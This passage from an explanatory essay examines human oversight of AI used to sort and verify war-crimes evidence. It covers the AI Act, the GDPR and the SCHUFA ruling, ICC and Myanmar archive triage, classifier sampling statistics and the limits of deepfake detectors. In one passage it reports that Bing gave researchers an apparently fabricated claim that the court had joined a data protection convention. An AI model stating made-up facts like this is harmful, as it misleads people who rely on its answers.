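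Another reply is to write rules for particular situations. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini suggest "if-then" rules for autonomous weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part states what a person must do. An investigating body could adopt a similar rule that if a statement identifies a suspect, an investigator must listen to that part of the recording.

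Tracking also becomes much less vague once someone has chosen a reason to test. If the reason is that readers must know how sure a witness was, testers can take a hundred interviews, mark every expression of doubt, and count how many survive in the summaries:

$$\text{recall of doubt} = \frac{\text{expressions of doubt kept in the summaries}}{\text{expressions of doubt in the recordings}}$$

Agreeing on the list of reasons is the hard part, because a defence lawyer, a survivor and a prosecutor may each want something different from the same summary.

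A more serious complaint is that organisations can meet the conditions on paper. Tracing requires "at least one" suitable person anywhere in the design or use of the system. A police force could point to an engineer at the vendor who understands the model thoroughly and has accepted responsibility in a contract. But that engineer has never seen the interview and cannot hold back the summary. The investigator can hold it back, but may know nothing about the model.

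Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule about authority and ability deals with this better than a score does. It rules out holding the engineer responsible for a file they cannot open, or the investigator for a flaw nobody told her about. To satisfy both this rule and tracing, an organisation has to combine understanding and authority in one person, or in people who talk to each other.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

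The EU's AI Act makes several of these ideas legally binding. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

According to the wording published by activeMind.legal and Mishcon de Reya, the provider must enable the overseer to know the system's relevant capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it.

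These are abilities, and a person can have all of them without using any. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers leaves design and context inadequately addressed as causes of the bias, and that a duty about "awareness" is hard to enforce. A vendor can put a warning on the screen but can't control how quickly a police unit expects officers to approve summaries. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

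Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In law enforcement, these include polygraphs and similar tools, and systems that police or prosecutors use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" (wording as reproduced by SpringLex). The section on the administration of justice covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

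The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify which systems count as high-risk. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines are still a draft, have no timetable for adoption, and will not be binding even when final. Their law enforcement examples of high-risk systems include tools that help police assess a witness's credibility by comparing statements with each other and with verified facts. A tool that only sorts documents into categories is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, provided that the sorting does not affect how anyone assesses the documents' reliability. A system that transcribes interviews and flags changes in tone may count as emotion recognition, which the Act lists separately.

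None of these examples covers a program that summarises an interview. A vendor would probably call it preparatory, which seems fair for interviews about opening hours. But if prosecutors use the summaries to decide which witnesses to believe, what the program leaves out affects the assessment of evidence. The classification depends largely on the purpose the provider declares. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its account of the draft that adding a human reviewer does not change the classification.

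These obligations do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules for Annex III systems, including those for evidence and courts, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) will apply from 2 August 2028.

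The Act covers systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A police force that buys an evidence tool in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its law enforcement rules do not cover an independent human rights group working on its own behalf. Such a group can still adopt Article 14 as a standard.

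### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive contains a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

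Under the GDPR, unlike the AI Act, a human reviewer can change which rules apply. If someone intervenes meaningfully, the decision is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 does not cover it. An organisation therefore has an incentive to install a reviewer for show. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidelines, which require involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must know all the relevant data, actually assess it, and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

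In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. A lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though a person at the lender made the final decision. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the outcome, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

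The ruling focuses on the stage that actually determines the outcome. If prosecutors almost always drop witnesses whom a program rates as unreliable, the rating may be the decision, whoever signs the letter. It is less clear whether this reasoning covers a summary, because the case concerned a probability about a person. An interview record is also not usually a decision with legal effects, although a refusal of asylum based on one certainly can be.

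### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has probably explained in the most detail what a reviewer needs for their review to be meaningful. It considered the question for the tax administration in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications. One of its concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration could not yet demonstrate that it did.

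General guidance followed in July 2025. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), discusses the reviewer, the technology, the work process and governance. Reviewers need information the algorithm lacks, or at least a way to get it. An algorithm may flag an exceptionally high amount as possible fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. An address field may be empty because the person's address is protected, and a reviewer who sees only the algorithm's data won't know the reason.

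Reviewers should also be able to correct or add information, and sometimes contact the person concerned. The authority warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if they have no opportunity to do this. The draft acknowledges that reviewers have their own biases, and it does not treat human judgement as generally superior.

An organisation that wants people to be able to refuse an algorithm's result must not only permit refusals but also accept reasons less exact than a score. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an assessor leaves a job interview convinced that the applicant lacks leadership qualities, then finds that software has given the applicant a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The assessor may give way because a feeling is harder to defend than a number. In its press release on the final guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority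 also says that time pressure and unclear systems can affect the decision.

In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asks EU institutions whether the power to override is in the reviewer's task description, whether there is a maximum workload for each shift, and whether operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check independently, with a set procedure for disagreements. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, so meeting every item does not prove compliance. The EDPS also warns that a system should not be used at all if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

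### An omitted hesitation

Imagine that a war crimes unit in an EU country interviews a refugee from the town with the bombed market. The interviewer asks whether the launcher he saw belonged to a particular brigade. He says yes, pauses for several seconds, and adds that he thinks so, but it was getting dark. A language model summarizes the two-hour interview in one page, which includes the sentence "The witness saw a launcher belonging to the brigade." An investigator who was not at the interview reads the page, finds it clear and approves it after one minute.

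Two hours of interview at an ordinary speaking pace come to around 14,000 words. She can read perhaps 250 of them in a minute, less than 2%. She has checked whether the summary makes sense but has not compared it with anything. We also assume that the tool counts as high-risk and that Article 14 already applies.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tracking | Fails. The summary would have been the same if the witness had been certain. |
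| Tracing | Fails. The investigator does not know that the model tends to drop hesitations, and the developer who might know has no responsibility for this file. |
| Responsibility in line with ability and authority | Fails. She can reject the page, but has neither the time nor the information to know that she should. |
| Article 14: ability to interpret the output correctly | Fails if the tool gives her no sign of what it leaves out and no easy way to reach the recording. |
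| Article 14: ability to override | Met. There is a "reject" button. |
| Dutch guidance: all relevant factors | Fails. She saw only what the model had selected. |

The override requirement is the easiest to demonstrate to an auditor, and it is the one that did least for the witness.

The investigator's signature does not repair the tracking failure. She would have approved the page whether or not the model had left out a hesitation, because both versions would have looked equally good to her. In terms of probability,

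$$\frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{hesitation omitted})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{nothing omitted})} \approx 1$$

A ratio of 1 means that the approval provides no evidence about whether the summary is complete. A prosecutor who sees the signature may well trust the summary more anyway.

Signing also doesn't give the investigator the understanding that tracing requires. It only makes her easy to identify afterwards. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) covers the Dutch authority's advice that organisations should not shift responsibility onto the assessor in this way. The EDPS similarly wants failures to lead to a review of the system instead of a search for a scapegoat. If the unit disciplines the investigator and keeps the one-minute routine, the next hesitation will disappear too.

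If a prosecutor later charged someone largely because of that sentence, the approval would also be weak proof of meaningful intervention, because the investigator had formal authority to change the text but had not considered the relevant data. A defence lawyer could make this argument using only the recording and the log, which shows one minute of review.

Suppose instead that the summary links each statement about the brigade to the matching moment in the recording, and that the unit expects her to listen to those passages. She hears the pause, adds "the witness was not certain; it was getting dark", and approves the page after twelve minutes. Her signature is the same as before, but she would have approved a different text if the man had answered without hesitating.

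## Using AI to collect and sort evidence

The investigator who approved the summary could have opened the recording, but in a large archive people never see most files, and software increasingly determines which ones they do see. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that prepares evidence of crimes there for use in court, reported in 2026 that it had collected more than 28 million items from over 1,600 sources. Its head, Nicholas Koumjian, told Swissinfo that even impoverished Rohingya, members of a persecuted Muslim minority, had phones and filmed thousands of videos as their villages burned.

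The mechanism's visual archive holds more than 5 million photos and videos. Looking at each for ten seconds would take one person about seven years of full-time work, and most videos need more than ten seconds.

### What the software does

Classifiers do the object recognition. Someone marks the frames in which a particular rocket or shoulder patch appears, and the classifier learns from them and scores every new frame. A person sets the score above which a frame counts as a find.

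Speech recognition turns speech in a video into text, and machine translation lets investigators search that text in a language they read. The errors from each step compound. If the transcription gets a village's name right 90% of the time and the translation preserves it 90% of the time, a search for the village will find only about 81% of the mentions.

Removing duplicate videos saves reviewers a great deal of viewing. Comparing hash values finds only exact copies, but platforms compress videos and users crop them, so programs also compute a looser fingerprint that is nearly the same for videos that look nearly the same. But the copy that the software keeps may not be the best one. Another upload might start eight seconds earlier and show who fired first, so grouping near-copies is safer than deleting them.

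To rank documents, reviewers usually label a few hundred as relevant or irrelevant, and the software orders the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones. The reviewers then label the documents at the top of the list, and the software uses those labels to improve the ranking. This method is good at finding documents similar to those already marked relevant, but less reliable at finding one unlike any the reviewers have seen, which might be the first evidence of a crime they were not investigating.

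Extraction programs pull names, places, dates and events out of text and put them into a database, so that an investigator can search for every mention of a certain colonel in March. Spelling is a constant problem because witnesses, journalists and translators may write the colonel's name in four different ways in Latin letters, and the database may then list the colonel as four different people.

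### The ICC prosecutor's office

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under Article 15 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, anyone can send its prosecutor information about such crimes. In May 2023, Karim Khan, then the prosecutor, launched OTPLink, a website for these submissions. In an ICC statement, he promised that AI would significantly reduce the time needed to review and act on them. Laucci (2026) reports that the court's member states ended Khan's mandate in July 2026 and that the two deputy prosecutors now lead the office.

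A sender can upload up to 1,000 files at a time. Claus Molitor heads the office's Preliminary Examination Unit. His summer school slides, *Preliminary examinations and investigations* (Molitor, 2026), put the intake at about 160 submissions a day and list automatic translation, summaries and image detection as uses of AI. Submissions about a country already under investigation go to the team working on it. Molitor's unit handles the others and sets aside those that are manifestly outside the court's jurisdiction or contain too little information.

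According to the ICC's *Office of the Prosecutor Annual Report 2024* (2024), the office received 74,803 submissions with 401,488 files between October 2023 and October 2024. It classed 59,399 submissions, almost 80%, as general correspondence. The remaining 15,404 were Article 15 communications, about eleven times as many as in the previous year. Most of these concerned existing investigations or prosecutions, and 2,701 needed individual assessment.

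"General correspondence" includes more than letters on other subjects. The office counted 37,200 submissions related to an open investigation or preliminary examination, but only 15,404 Article 15 communications. If the categories don't overlap, as the totals suggest, at least 21,796 submissions about open matters were classed as general correspondence. Many of these may be petitions or opinions, but the published figures don't show whether they are.

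*The ICC enters into the future* (Kuczyńska, 2024) describes how dedicated teams of staff sort submissions by type and by situation, and finds nothing to suggest that the software makes decisions of its own. How far the staff depend on the software is much less clear, because the office's general descriptions do not show whether any specific decision has rested on AI-processed data. A staff member who classifies a letter in Dari from a machine summary of a machine translation has little more control over the result than the investigator who approved the one-page interview summary.

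OTPLink is part of Project Harmony, the office's new evidence system. Two other parts are eVault, which stores electronic evidence permanently and records what happens to it, and eDiscovery, which staff use to search, review and analyse the material. The planned functions include transcription, translation, comparison of faces and voices, and searches for patterns in video. Kuczyńska quotes the office's hope that work that took four to six weeks "might now be accomplished within a few hours or minutes". This forecast is about speed, and the office's public figures also cover volume and time rather than how often the tools are wrong.

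Its other claims are also hard to test. The office expects Harmony to reduce human bias, according to JusticeInfo, but without error rates outsiders cannot tell whether the software has replaced one bias with another. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report on activities and programme performance of the International Criminal Court* (2025) calls new technologies and OTPLink "instrumental" to progress in the Libya investigation, but much of their contribution might come from a better way of uploading files.

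Much of the office's work is still manual. Its analysts work out where videos were filmed, look for disinformation and weigh sources against each other. Before collecting anything online, one analyst maps which sites people in a country use, by gender and age. A cyber investigator has written tools for saving web pages that automate "only the routine part" of the job, and a person does the rest.

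The office also depends on its suppliers. In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, the American program behind eDiscovery, according to Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025). It pays another $1.2 million for Microsoft's cloud. US sanctions against the court could disrupt both arrangements. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan said in December 2025 that the court was looking for alternatives to Microsoft, Middle East Eye (2025) reported. If a supplier had to cut the court off, staff might be unable to open the archive to review evidence.

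### Myanmar, Uwazi and the conflict archives

The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar uses image detection mainly as a search tool. Investigators choose an item, such as a specific weapon or a military badge, and the program searches the whole visual archive for it. The program also marks graphic images, which helps keep staff from seeing them unprepared. For documents, the Mechanism has AI-supported translation from Burmese into English and is adding functions to its Case Analysis Platform. Investigators use this platform to extract and annotate facts from the evidence and organise them around what a court must find to establish a crime. For example, if the charge requires that a commander knew about an attack, they can group the facts that bear on that knowledge.

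The mechanism's staff still judge each item's relevance and its value as proof. They also place great weight on interviewing witnesses in person and hold 756 witness statements and screening notes. The mechanism's account of its AI tools contains no error rates for translation or detection.

A missed badge is usually less serious in a search than in an intake filter, because the photo stays in the archive and another investigator may find it next year by searching for a vehicle. Staff may never look again at a submission they have filed as general correspondence.

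The non-profit HURIDOCS develops Uwazi, a database program for human rights groups. *AI for Human Rights*, by HURIDOCS executive director Danna Ingleton, lists Uwazi functions that gather documents from several sources, translate more than 22 languages, and extract names, dates, topics and whole paragraphs. According to HURIDOCS, there were 546 Uwazi databases with more than 2.9 million records in 2025. One is the charity Plan International's Girls' Rights Platform, which collects human rights documents and categorises them by topic and affected group, according to *AI for Human Rights Monitoring* (Mirković, 2025).

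HURIDOCS does not switch on every AI function for every group, and it wants experts to control how each one works. Its models and code are public, so a group with the right skills can inspect them or run them without depending on a single company. But Ingleton gives no figures for how accurately the models extract names or topics. If the software files a UN resolution under the wrong topic, readers can probably still find it by its title. Missing a prisoner's name in a scanned list is more serious, because that name may be the only trace of the person.

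Civil society groups have built similar archives for individual wars. The Syrian Archive and the Commission for International Justice and Accountability have preserved online videos and other evidence from Syria. For Ukraine, Mnemonic keeps the Ukrainian Archive, while eyeWitness to Atrocities and the investigative group Bellingcat also gather material. Some of these groups verify what they collect and write reports that prosecutors can use. Comparable figures on how well AI sorts their archives are hard to find. The evidence a prosecutor receives from one of these groups also depends on what its software and staff left out.

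### The videos nobody opens

Sorting is usually the only decision anyone makes about the items at the bottom of the list, even though it looks like preparation for later decisions. Similarly, in the SCHUFA case, a score largely determined the outcome before a person at the lender became involved. But the lender at least knew there was an applicant, whereas a reviewer who never opens a video doesn't know what was in it.

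Suppose a group has 200,000 videos, of which 2,000 are relevant to its investigation. Its classifier finds 90% of the relevant videos (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the irrelevant ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 1,800 | 9,900 | 11,700 |
| Set aside | 200 | 188,100 | 188,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

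Precision is the share of the flagged videos that are relevant:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1{,}800}{11{,}700} \approx 15\%$$

Reviewers will watch six or seven of the videos the AI flags for each one they can use. Irrelevant videos outnumber relevant ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces thousands of false positives.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this classifier as 95% accurate, since it sorts about 190,000 of the 200,000 videos correctly. But a program that rejected every video would be 99% accurate. Investigators should therefore ask for recall and precision separately, and for the test material used to measure them.

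They also have to choose the threshold. Suppose a lower one would raise recall to 97% but raise the false-positive rate to 15%. The number of missed videos would fall from 200 to 60, and the number to review would grow from 11,700 to 31,640. At two minutes a video, finding the extra 140 would take about 665 more hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the case, because the 140 videos might repeat what the group already has or include the only view of the launcher. Somebody who knows the case should choose the threshold rather than leave it at a default setting.

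The group can't calculate the number of missed videos as we just did, because it doesn't know in advance how many are relevant. It can estimate the number by drawing a random sample from the discards and having people watch it. Suppose they watch 3,000 and find nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the discards is relevant, the chance of drawing 3,000 irrelevant videos in a row is about (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

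$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The group can say with 95% confidence that it has missed no more than about 188 relevant videos (0.1% of 188,300). This follows from the statistical rule of three, which says that if *n* random checks find nothing, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as much checking, so lowering it to about 19 videos would mean watching 30,000 discards.

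In this example the true number is 200, slightly more than the bound. A sample of 3,000 would contain about three of the missed videos on average, but about 4% of the time it would contain none, and the group's bound would be slightly too low. The 95% confidence level allows for such samples. If the sample contained three, the best estimate would be 188 missed videos and the upper bound just under 490, which might persuade the group to lower its threshold and sort again.

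The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewers recognise relevant videos. Checking the 3,000 discarded videos with the highest scores is a sensible way to find borderline cases, but it doesn't give this bound because they aren't a random sample. A random sample doesn't give it either if a tired reviewer clicks through the videos without paying attention.

### Which videos the software misses

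An overall recall of 90% can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 1,600 of the relevant videos are in a country's main language and 400 are in a minority language. If recall is 95% for the main language and 70% for the minority language, the classifier finds 1,520 and 280 videos, or 1,800 of the 2,000. Videos in the minority language make up a fifth of the relevant videos but 120 of the 200 that the classifier missed.

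Such differences are likely wherever software has had fewer examples to learn from. Mirković warns that missing or skewed data can cause a system to miss violations against a whole community. The Myanmar mechanism, for example, investigates crimes in Chin, Kachin, Rakhine and other states where many people speak languages other than Burmese. A tool that translates Burmese well may be of little use for a voice message in Rohingya.

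Some crimes are also easier for software to detect than others. Image detection suits air strikes and burned villages because craters, weapons and flames are visible. Starvation and deportation may appear in a video only as a queue or a bus. In testimony, a survivor of rape may say that soldiers "took me to the other room" and then stop talking, and software that searches for words about sexual violence will find none. Kuczyńska notes that social norms leave gaps in the documentation of harm to men and women, which a model trained on existing records can repeat.

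A random sample of all discards is a weak check on this. If 40 of the missed videos came from one village, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them more than half the time. Sampling each language or source separately works better. If 20,000 of the discards are in the minority language, and investigators check 3,000 of them and find nothing relevant, the upper bound on missed items in that language is about 20. Investigators can also run the classifier on relevant items they found by other means, such as videos a witness handed over in person, and count how many it flags.

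Evidence that helps a suspect can disappear in a similar way. The ICC prosecutor must look for both incriminating and exonerating evidence, and disclose the exonerating evidence to the defence. Suppose prosecutors suspect a brigade commander of ordering the strike on the market, and a shopkeeper's video shows the brigade's only launcher under repair 60 kilometres away that afternoon. The video shows no explosions or casualties, so a classifier trained on videos of attacks would rank it near the bottom, although it could be the most important video in the archive for the commander. A ranking system trained on the reviewers' choices may make this worse, because reviewers who believe the commander is guilty will mostly label videos that fit that belief.

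The overall recall figure wouldn't reveal the problem, since a handful of exonerating videos hardly changes a total of 2,000. The office could write a separate definition of what would help the defence, preferably with someone who has worked as defence counsel, then run a separate search for that material and sample its discards too. It should also keep the rejected material and let the defence search it using its own terms, because a lawyer can't request a video that nobody knows exists. In *The Use of AI at the ICC*, the international lawyers McIntyre and Vialle argue that the opacity of AI systems makes their output hard to contest and so threatens equality of arms, the principle that neither side should be at a substantial disadvantage.

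### Filtering what victims send

Critics of the ICC's system worry most about people who write to the court and never learn what happened to their submission. McIntyre and Vialle pointed in 2023 to the prosecutor's plan to use automated transcription and translation for "rapid filtration of incoming information". They found no data protection framework on the court's website, and no sign that the office had considered whether its AI would comply with human rights standards. A query to Microsoft's Bing returned the answer that the court had joined a European data protection convention, but they found no evidence for this and suspected a fabrication.

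Shreya Shankar, a doctoral researcher in Hamburg, raises legal and psychological objections. The legal objection rests on the Rome Statute, under which the prosecutor "shall" analyse the seriousness of the information received. Shankar reads this as a duty towards every communication. The duty doesn't obviously rule out software, but glancing at an automatic summary seems a superficial form of analysis.

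The psychological objection is that victims may change their accounts to suit an algorithm they know nothing about. Shankar compares them with Airbnb hosts, some of whom kept reopening their listings because they believed this would improve their ranking, while others falsely described their homes as safe for children. Similarly, a victim might fill a statement with legal terms from the Rome Statute, or not write at all without the backing of a well-known organisation. Shankar acknowledges that nobody has measured this among people who write to the court. If victims did borrow legal terms, a defence lawyer could use them to suggest that someone had coached the witness.

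Some people may never submit evidence for the software to filter. OTPLink's interface was only in English when it launched, as Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court* pointed out that summer. An earlier form for Afghanistan was available in Dari and Pashto, but few people apart from interested lawyers and civil society organisations knew about it. The article also says a government under investigation could submit doctored material, for instance with one army's uniform swapped for another's, to make the software misclassify it.

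The reply to the critics is that without AI, no one would ever examine most of the material. Just Security's article warns about AI but still expects machine learning to help with the influx of submissions. In the example of the 200,000 videos, a group with time to watch 11,700 would find about 117 relevant ones by picking at random, but finds 1,800 with the classifier. The 200 that the classifier misses are a real loss, but random selection would miss 1,883.

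Real investigators start with the languages they can read, the organisations they trust and the incidents they have heard of, rather than picking at random. This finds more than 117 videos, but victims can't see how the videos were filtered, and usually nobody measures the filter's recall. The reply is therefore a strong argument for using AI to sort, but a much weaker one for leaving the discards unchecked, since checking a sample takes little time compared with what the software saves.

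The same check would work at the ICC. The office classed 59,399 submissions as general correspondence in 2023–24. People who had not seen the AI summaries could read a random 3,000 of these in the original language, attachments included. That is about 19 days' intake at the current rate. If they found none that belonged elsewhere, the office could say with 95% confidence that it had misfiled at most about 59 of the 59,399.

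## Which verification decisions people must keep

Once software has sorted an archive and someone has checked a sample of what it set aside, investigators must decide what the remaining items prove. The Berkeley Protocol, the manual from OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, divides this work into analysis of the source, the digital file and its content. Investigators then compare the results, because an honest person can post an unedited video but name the wrong town.

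A finding such as "this brigade fired the missile that hit the market" depends on eight decisions. Investigators decide whether each item is authentic, where and when someone recorded it, whether its sources are independent, and whether a witness is credible. They also decide whether they may safely use the material, what the facts amount to in law, whether the evidence meets the standard of proof, and whether to release the result. AI can now contribute to all eight, but the case for leaving the decision to a person is much stronger for some than for others.

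### Authenticity and deepfake detectors

Analysts usually start with a file's metadata, such as the time and coordinates a phone stores with a video. Social media platforms often convert uploads to a new format, and the metadata then describes the new file. A clip of the market might therefore show a creation time two days after the strike even though nobody tampered with it. Analysts also look for edits and read the uploader's other posts to see whether that person seems to be in the country.

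AI can extract metadata from thousands of files, search for older copies and flag frames that look edited. It can also estimate whether an image or voice is AI-generated. Deepfake detectors, which make this estimate, are classifiers trained on real and generated examples. Researchers often measure them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

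Deepfake detectors perform poorly outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on a purpose-built set of more than 500,000 high-quality fake images. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%, and ordinary JPEG compression could make the results significantly worse. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes that people had shared on social media. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all of them struggled, and simple edits could fool them, especially in video.

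Another benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, consists of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Halving the AUC would reduce even a near-perfect laboratory score to the level of guessing. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that these accuracy figures were also markedly lower than vendors' marketing claims. Generators and detectors have changed since 2024, so the exact numbers may be out of date.

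In March 2023 WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which journalists and human rights defenders can send suspicious files to forensic experts. WITNESS lists cases from India, Mexico, Ghana, Sudan, Ukraine, Venezuela and Georgia. Detectors are very accurate when someone speaks to the camera with clear sound and no background noise, but WITNESS (2025) considers such recordings the exception. Its *Submission to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, written for the UK Parliament, reports that detectors do worse on African languages, noisy audio and compressed video.

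Detectors would probably also struggle with footage of the market strike, because a clip of smoke over a market may not show any faces. In June 2025, an AI-manipulated video of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran spread online. Several forensic teams found that many of the most advanced detectors rely on people being in the shot and have mainly learned to spot manipulated faces, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* recounts. A month later, investigators ran into nearly the same limitation with a suspected fake of an explosion on Borhan Street in Iran.

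WITNESS responded with a benchmark called TRIED, which assesses whether a detector is accurate and whether people can access, understand and use it. The organisation also worked with Microsoft and Northwestern University on a test set of more than 50,000 fakes, about 40,000 of them audio. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) describes tricks a realistic test should cover, such as inserting a few generated frames into real footage or lowering the resolution to hide flaws.

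False alarms do a different kind of harm by casting doubt on genuine evidence. In a 2026 test by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, the detector ZeroGPT classified three of 15 real images as fake. Hive and Sightengine got all 15 right, but with so few images, their false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 18% (at 95% confidence).

Genuine clips usually outnumber fakes, so most alarms can be false, just as most of the flagged videos in the sorting example were irrelevant. With 20 fakes among 1,000 clips, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine clips would be wrong in about 84% of its alarms. A government that wants to dismiss the footage could run the same tool and publish only the alarms. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes how people misused the appearance of forensic analysis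 in the 2026 war. One example is an image that purports to be a heatmap analysis of a photo from Iran.

For now, an investigator should treat a detector's score as one clue and find out what kind of material its makers tested it on. The most useful next step is often to contact the person who filmed the clip and ask for the original file and whatever they recorded just before and after it.

### Place, time and independence

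The minaret and the shopfronts can show where someone filmed the market, and shadows can help to show when. The height of the sun above the horizon follows from

$$\tan(\text{sun's elevation}) = \frac{\text{height of an object}}{\text{length of its shadow}}$$

If a two-metre signpost casts a two-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. In most places that happens once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which. The sun also takes nearly the same path across the sky on two dates each year, one on either side of the summer solstice, so a shadow alone may not be enough to tell a strike in May from one in July.

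Software does the geometry of geolocation faster and with fewer mistakes than a person, and AI can also suggest the location. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) discusses GeoLocator, which inferred a precise location from a single photograph, although its developers tested it on only three social media posts. An analyst can easily check such a suggestion by looking at a satellite image of the place to see whether a landmark in the photograph, such as a minaret, is there.

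A correct location does not prove that the event happened. Video generators still struggle to reproduce the details of real places consistently, but Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* warns that this is unlikely to last. Forgers can already add or remove objects in authentic footage, and a recognisable landmark makes the altered clip more convincing. If someone adds an explosion to a real video of a market, every shopfront will still match. The analyst has to check the part of the picture that supports the claim, for example by looking for a crater in a satellite image from the next day.

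To establish that sources are independent, investigators need to trace each item to its origin. AI makes this much easier by grouping near-copies and finding the earliest public upload. But OHCHR and the Human Rights Center prefer to call that upload the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier one or shared the video privately before it became public. Two eyewitness posts with different wording may both come from one message in a neighbourhood chat group that no search tool can read, but an investigator can ask both people how they know what they wrote. Someone also needs to look into sources' affiliations and income, since two organisations with the same funder may be less independent than they appear.

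### Whether to believe a witness

International judges assess the credibility of a witness separately from the reliability of the testimony. An honest shopkeeper, for example, may have been too far away to read the number on a truck. When testimony reaches investigators as a video, they have to authenticate the recording and then verify the statements in it, because a genuine recording can contain a lie.

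Language models can compare a two-hour interview with an earlier statement, the weather records and fifty other accounts, and list every conflict with a link to the passage, including some that a tired lawyer would miss. But a contradiction may come from a translator, a badly phrased question or the ordinary effects of fear on memory. A coached witness may produce no contradictions at all, and a program that equates consistency with honesty will rate that witness above an honest one whose account contains contradictions.

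The interviewer has to put the important contradictions to the witness and listen to the explanation. If the witness said in March that the shelling started on Tuesday and now says Wednesday, the interviewer can fairly ask why, and the answer might be that it started after midnight. Someone who reads only the list of contradictions won't learn this, so whoever judges the witness's credibility should conduct the interview or at least listen to the recording.

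### Consent, safety and HearsayBench

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley say investigators should include identifying information in their analysis only if the people identified have consented and the information serves a direct investigative purpose. Even material without names can be dangerous, because someone may combine several harmless details to identify a witness. Public footage raises the same concerns. In December 2025, the Institute for International Criminal Investigations (IICI) and the Berkeley center announced a guide to open-source work on conflict-related sexual violence. It covers consent for publicly available material and the protection of survivors whom investigators come across by chance.

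AI can search a draft for names, faces and other identifying details more thoroughly than a hurried editor, but judging what will happen to a person if those details come out is harder. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related ability by measuring whether language models give usable advice to people who cannot exercise rights they formally have.

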